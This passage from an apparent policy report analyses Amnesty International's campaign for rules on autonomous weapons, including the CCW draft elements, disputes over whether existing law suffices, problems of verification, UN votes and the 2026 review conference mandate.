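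The elements offer much less on Amnesty's other demands. The July draft did not ban systems that target people and had dropped an earlier limit to military objectives by nature, as the ICRC complained in August. States then weakened the text further. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version refers only to humanitarian law. In den Bosch described the relevant law as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could leave some room for human rights law during a war. Neither wording covers police use of these systems at a demonstration in peacetime.

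The references to design and development were also removed. Under the December draft, states were not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer weapons that could not be used in compliance with humanitarian law. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, the chair dropped a paragraph that covered manufacturing because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk of weapons being diverted to other users.

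Human Rights Watch also reports that references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were cut. Commanders need a weapon to be predictable so that they know what it is likely to attack, and investigators need it to be traceable so that they can reconstruct why it attacked. The cuts therefore weaken both human control and accountability, on which most of Amnesty's case depends. However, the chair said that the elements still require people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

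Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, urged states to apply the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". But the American and Turkish delegations afterwards spoke of "control and human judgment", which suggests that "human" now qualifies only judgement. A government could then argue that software supplies some of the control. The December draft already used "context-appropriate" instead of the campaigners' word "meaningful".

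Human Rights Watch nevertheless called the adopted text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Before the adoption, it had said that a ban on targeting people and references to human rights law could wait until those negotiations. Stop Killer Robots took a similar view of the earlier draft. The strategy is risky because, under the consensus rule, the states that removed provisions in September could also keep them out of a protocol. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the elements bind nobody for now and that the November conference ended without a mandate to turn them into a treaty.

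### Whether existing law is enough

Russia's delegation told the September preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and said autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

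Türkiye told the experts that their references to control and human judgement created no standards beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control. It opposes using the text as a step towards a binding treaty and would prefer a framework that records where states agree. The United States asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply and for voluntary exchanges about national practice, but did not say at the meeting that existing law was sufficient.

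The objection has some force, because humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to review whether new weapons would be lawful. Amnesty's own reasoning also supports the objection. If a police robot cannot meet the existing standards on force, using it is already unlawful, and a new treaty may seem unnecessary.

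The ICRC replies that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but leaves some questions unanswered. The law does not specify how long a drone may search or how much an operator must know about it. If each state decides what human control means, as Russia's position would allow, one army can require an officer to approve every target while another requires only that somebody launch the drone, and both can claim to comply. Austria warned the preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

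States also have different existing obligations. Türkiye reminded the experts that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, and said that each state should conduct weapons reviews according to its own obligations. Amnesty had other doubts about these reviews in 2015, because Article 36 does not explain how to conduct one, few countries were known to have a formal procedure, and governments often disclosed little about the results. The reviews also do not cover how police might use a weapon. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants the review and testing measures in the experts' text to become binding.

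A specific prohibition would also apply earlier than a general rule. Lawyers often argue about whether a strike broke the rule against indiscriminate attacks after people have died, whereas a ban on drones that hunt people would bar a defence ministry from ordering them. But humanitarian law lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers, so this ban would create new law, not just clarify existing law. Campaigners have to persuade states to give up a weapon that they might sometimes be able to use lawfully.

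Switzerland suggested a possible compromise that combines binding and political commitments. States could put the prohibitions in a protocol and leave detailed testing standards to a document they could revise more easily. This would not satisfy Russia or Türkiye, but it might address India's concern that rules should keep pace with the technology and not hold back legitimate research.

### Checking compliance

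Even states that agreed on the rules would find it hard to check whether others were following them. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same airframe, camera and warhead and differ only in their software. An army could show inspectors a drone whose operator chose every target, then later load software that lets the drone choose targets itself.

Inspectors could not detect the change by counting weapons. They would need to examine the source code and perhaps the training data. Armies have good reason to keep both secret, because an enemy could use them to learn how to deceive the weapon. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the experts' text should require states to share either. The December draft relied on each state to investigate and report violations through its own procedures.

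The definition based on capability would help inspectors a little, since they would not have to prove what the designers intended, but they would still have to find out what the software could do. Rules about human control are harder to check, because an outsider cannot see how long an officer had to consider a target. Reliable mission records might show this, which is another reason to regret the loss of traceability.

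States can agree to prohibit a weapon without inspectors, as they did in the protocol on blinding lasers. But a drone strike may leave little evidence of whether a person chose the target, and a government that expects its rivals to cheat has a reason to keep autonomous software ready. The ban on targeting people might be the easiest to monitor, because investigators could search captured drones for software that recognises human bodies. Finding that software would not prove a violation, though, since a drone might carry it to avoid hitting people.

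## How Amnesty presses states, and what the talks have produced

Amnesty began by asking for a ban through the CCW, lost patience with that forum in 2021, and has since backed any process that might get states to negotiate. Many more governments now support a treaty, but states have not begun negotiating one in any forum.

### The first meetings and the 2018 call for negotiations

In 2013 the CCW's members agreed only to an informal meeting of experts. They held one in each of the next three years and created the formal expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Amnesty worked mainly through publications in this period. Its 2014 statement to the Human Rights Council urged every government to draw up a national policy on autonomous weapons, including less-lethal ones. In April 2015, as the experts met for the second time, Amnesty released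 its briefing on policing and called for a ban "both on the battlefield and in policing". Nobody at these meetings had authority to negotiate, so asking for national policies was a sensible start. To write a policy, a ministry must first settle its position, and campaigners can later quote the policy back to it.

On 27 August 2018, the day the expert group opened a five-day session, Amnesty asked states to support negotiating a ban and to agree "an ambitious mandate". It also asked them to discuss policing, which it said the talks had largely overlooked. Twenty-six states had called for a total ban that April, among them Austria, Brazil and Egypt. China wanted a protocol against using fully autonomous weapons. Amnesty said France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a binding prohibition and were already developing such weapons.

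Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Amnesty International USA's *Public opposition to killer robots grows* (2019) reports that Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States indicated at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2018 that they would not support such negotiations. Because the CCW decides by consensus, this was enough to block them. In 2019, states agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles.

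### What the polls measured

The coalition had meanwhile commissioned an Ipsos poll of between 500 and 1,000 people in each of 26 countries, carried out in December 2018. Ipsos described weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, and asked people how they felt about their use in war. On average 61 per cent were opposed. Two thirds of the opponents, or about 40 per cent of everyone asked, said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Just over half of the opponents worried that the weapons would be unaccountable. Amnesty International USA published the results in January 2019 and argued that the states blocking a ban were "totally out of step with public opinion".

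Amnesty read too much into the figures. It said opposition was growing because a similar survey in January 2017 had found 56 per cent opposed. But that survey covered only 23 countries, and the change in countries may explain part of the rise. In the United States, 52 per cent were opposed, but even a perfectly random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of error of about three points, so opponents may not have been a majority. The results for South Korea (74 per cent) and Russia (59 per cent) are clearer, but the Russian public has few ways to influence its government's arms policy.

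A newer Ipsos survey for the coalition, in 28 countries at the end of 2020, again found just over three in five people opposed. Ipsos did not ask in either survey what people would want if an enemy already had the weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested this on Americans in 2016 and found that support rose when he told them that other countries were developing autonomous weapons, or that the weapons would protect American troops. The Ipsos polls are therefore decent evidence that people dislike the idea, but only weak evidence that they would still oppose it in a crisis.

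### Looking beyond the CCW

The CCW's Sixth Review Conference ended in December 2021 without agreement on rules, after opposition particularly from Russia and the United States. By then 68 countries wanted a legal instrument, and ministers from Austria and New Zealand had called for new law, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*. Amnesty adviser Verity Coyle concluded that committed states should start an "external process" like those that had produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties. This was a change of strategy for Amnesty, which had asked the CCW for a better mandate in 2018 and now wanted supporters to go ahead without the states that kept refusing one.

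In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in San José, Costa Rica, for the first regional conference on autonomous weapons. Observer governments, UN representatives, the ICRC and campaigners also took part. More than 30 countries signed a communiqué calling for international law with both prohibitions and regulations. Agnès Callamard, Amnesty's secretary general, endorsed it the same day. In Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots*, she asked for legal "red lines" around the production and use of the weapons, and welcomed the decision to work in forums other than the CCW, where talks had "stalled".

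Callamard again brought up policing, including systems that use data to predict crime. Amnesty sees these systems as part of the same problem as autonomous weapons, because in both cases software makes judgements about people that the law expects officials to make. But they are not autonomous weapons, and a weapons treaty would be unlikely to cover them. Broadening the campaign's subject also makes it easier for a reluctant government to say the subject is unclear.

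The communiqué created no obligations, but it gave governments outside the main military powers a common position. Other governments copied the format. Caribbean states issued their own declaration that September, and conferences followed in the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria.

### The votes in New York

Later in 2023, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, which asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on autonomous weapons and report on them. Russia had objected in committee that the text was an attempt to undermine what states had built in the CCW (United Nations, 2023). Two weeks after the committee voted, the CCW's members told their expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument". The committee's vote may have helped to persuade them, since states that want to keep a subject in one forum have reason to show progress there, but the timing alone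 does not prove this.

The Assembly has adopted further resolutions each year. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* gives the number of votes in favour in 2023 and 2024, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the full result for 2025.

| Resolution | Adopted | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
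| 79/62 | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 80/57 | 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to every state (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). Officials from 96 countries, including at least two dozen outside the CCW, attended on 12 and 13 May 2025. The talks covered human rights, which Amnesty had wanted on the agenda since 2014. Human Rights Watch reports that Algeria, El Salvador and Ireland raised the right to life, while Austria, Costa Rica and others asked who would be accountable for unlawful attacks. However, the resolution did not give the meeting the power to decide to negotiate a treaty.

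The 2025 resolution called on the CCW in Geneva to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations", in the words of Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The resolution's preamble affirms that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons. At the same session, the United States, Russia and Israel voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a further General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

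These majorities are weaker evidence of support for a treaty than campaigners would like, because a government gives up almost nothing by voting for more talks. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Reuters put the number at around 100 in November. Only 76 states had said by September that they were ready to move to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch.

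### The approach to the 2026 review conference

Support for negotiating from the CCW draft grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany but not the United Kingdom, declared the draft good enough to negotiate from. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* points out that British ministers had answered questions about a treaty by citing the CCW's existing mandate. Four more states joined in November. In March 2026 a group of African states and others joined during a single week of talks, taking the total past 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a peace organisation that follows the meetings.

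The forum was getting weaker. States struggled to find anyone to chair the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025, and delegates skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme. In *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025), Stop Killer Robots described this as part of a deliberate effort to undermine the convention. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the president of the ICRC had asked for a treaty by 2026. The expert group's chair, In den Bosch, said in March that states would realistically miss that deadline (Al-Monitor, 2026).

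The coalition still asked the November conference for a negotiating mandate, limited to one year. Article 8 of the CCW also offered a way around a veto. Any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it. By September, 70 of the 128 parties had said they supported moving to negotiations, five more than a majority requires. But some of these governments may not want to force negotiations on the United States and Russia. Article 8 also does not provide for adopting the finished protocol by majority vote, and opponents would argue that adoption requires consensus.

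Amnesty joined other rights groups in a public appeal on 12 November, four days before the conference. One of its programme directors told Common Dreams that "meaningful constraints need to be put in place now". Human Rights Watch warned the same day, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also called for a treaty, and Guterres urged delegates by video to move towards negotiations.

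### What states agreed on 21 November

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations. According to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak. He says states never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they spent the whole week in informal meetings. After talks through the last night, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Rauf says Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

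The text's use of "elaborate" instead of "negotiate", which critics have concentrated on, matters less than they suggest. In 2009 the General Assembly convened the conference on the Arms Trade Treaty to "elaborate a legally binding instrument", and the result was a treaty. But unlike the 2009 decision, the 2026 decision does not say that the instrument will be legally binding, so states could settle for a political declaration, or agree on nothing if one of them objects.

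The decision is still a small advance on the previous mandate, which called only for elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described it as a "significant achievement", but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The physicist Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to just talk for a fourteenth year. ABC News quoted all three, along with the campaigner Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, but nobody from Amnesty.

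Nakamitsu's reading depends on Russia and the United States accepting in 2028 what they refused in 2026, and neither gave any sign that it would. The delay is also a problem because armies that buy autonomous weapons in the meantime will have more to give up.

### Treaties without the major powers

The alternative is the external process that Coyle proposed in 2021. Canada started one in 1996, after a CCW review conference had produced only weak rules on landmines, and states signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines the following year. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after CCW member states did not agree to open negotiations in 2006, and had a treaty by 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty. Rauf thinks that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are increasingly willing to follow this example, but will probably wait to see what happens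 in the CCW by 2028.

The ICRC cites the landmine and cluster munition treaties as proof that states can successfully ban unacceptable weapons. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The treaties also seem to have influenced countries that didn't join. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, partly blaming a political climate that made it hard to get sales approved. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades after 1991, though the treaty can't be the only reason, since the country had stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty existed.

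The war in Ukraine is the main evidence on the other side. Russia has used cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines there on a large scale. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, even though Ukraine belonged to the landmine treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had kept to the mine ban while they felt safe, but then decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack and thought they might need the mines. Sceptics can reasonably argue that a weapons treaty without the major powers mostly binds states that had little use for the weapon.

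Autonomous weapons are probably harder to ban than mines. Many armies had come to think mines were of limited value, but they expect autonomy to matter more every year, especially where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. A state on Russia's border would be reluctant to give up autonomy alone. Campaigners would also find it harder to shame a manufacturer, since the same drone can be legal or illegal depending on its software. The ICRC's other precedent, the pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers, is weaker now that forces have used autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

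For policing, however, the absence of the major powers matters much less. A state whose police give up autonomous tear gas drones is at no military disadvantage against a neighbour that keeps them, and the people it polices benefit whether or not Russia has signed. A treaty made outside the CCW could also cover policing from the start, because the convention's exclusion of riots would not apply. Amnesty therefore has a stronger reason to prefer a process outside the CCW than organisations concerned mainly with the battlefield do.

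### How much of this is Amnesty's doing

Governments moved the talks forward. Austria led the resolutions in the General Assembly, Costa Rica hosted the first regional conference, and Brazil presented the joint statement of the states ready to negotiate. Guterres and the ICRC set the 2026 deadline. Among campaigners, Article 36 supplied the central phrase and Human Rights Watch ran the coalition for its first nine years. Amnesty contributed its reputation, its publications and a large membership that can write to ministers, but nobody can isolate its effect because so many organisations were asking for the same thing.

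Amnesty's strongest claim to have influenced the talks is on policing and human rights law. It raised both in 2014, when the talks dealt almost entirely with war. The UN Human Rights Committee later adopted a rule close to what Amnesty had asked for, and the General Assembly's 2025 resolution mentions human rights law. But Human Rights Watch made the same case and handed out a new report on it at the New York talks. The argument has so far failed in Geneva, where states wrote the only text that might become a treaty.

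The work of Amnesty's national sections is easier to assess, because each has a particular government to persuade. The British section had the "Escape the Scan" filter, and the coalition collects petition signatures and encourages people to lobby their politicians. In September 2025 the United Kingdom still had not joined the 42 states. The filter may have raised awareness of the issue, but there is little sign that it changed the ministry's position.

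Amnesty listed France among the opponents of a binding prohibition in 2018, but by 2025 France was ready to negotiate. It had worked with Germany and other European states on the two-tier approach, which Amnesty also supported by 2023. France still did not support the total ban that Amnesty had demanded in 2018.
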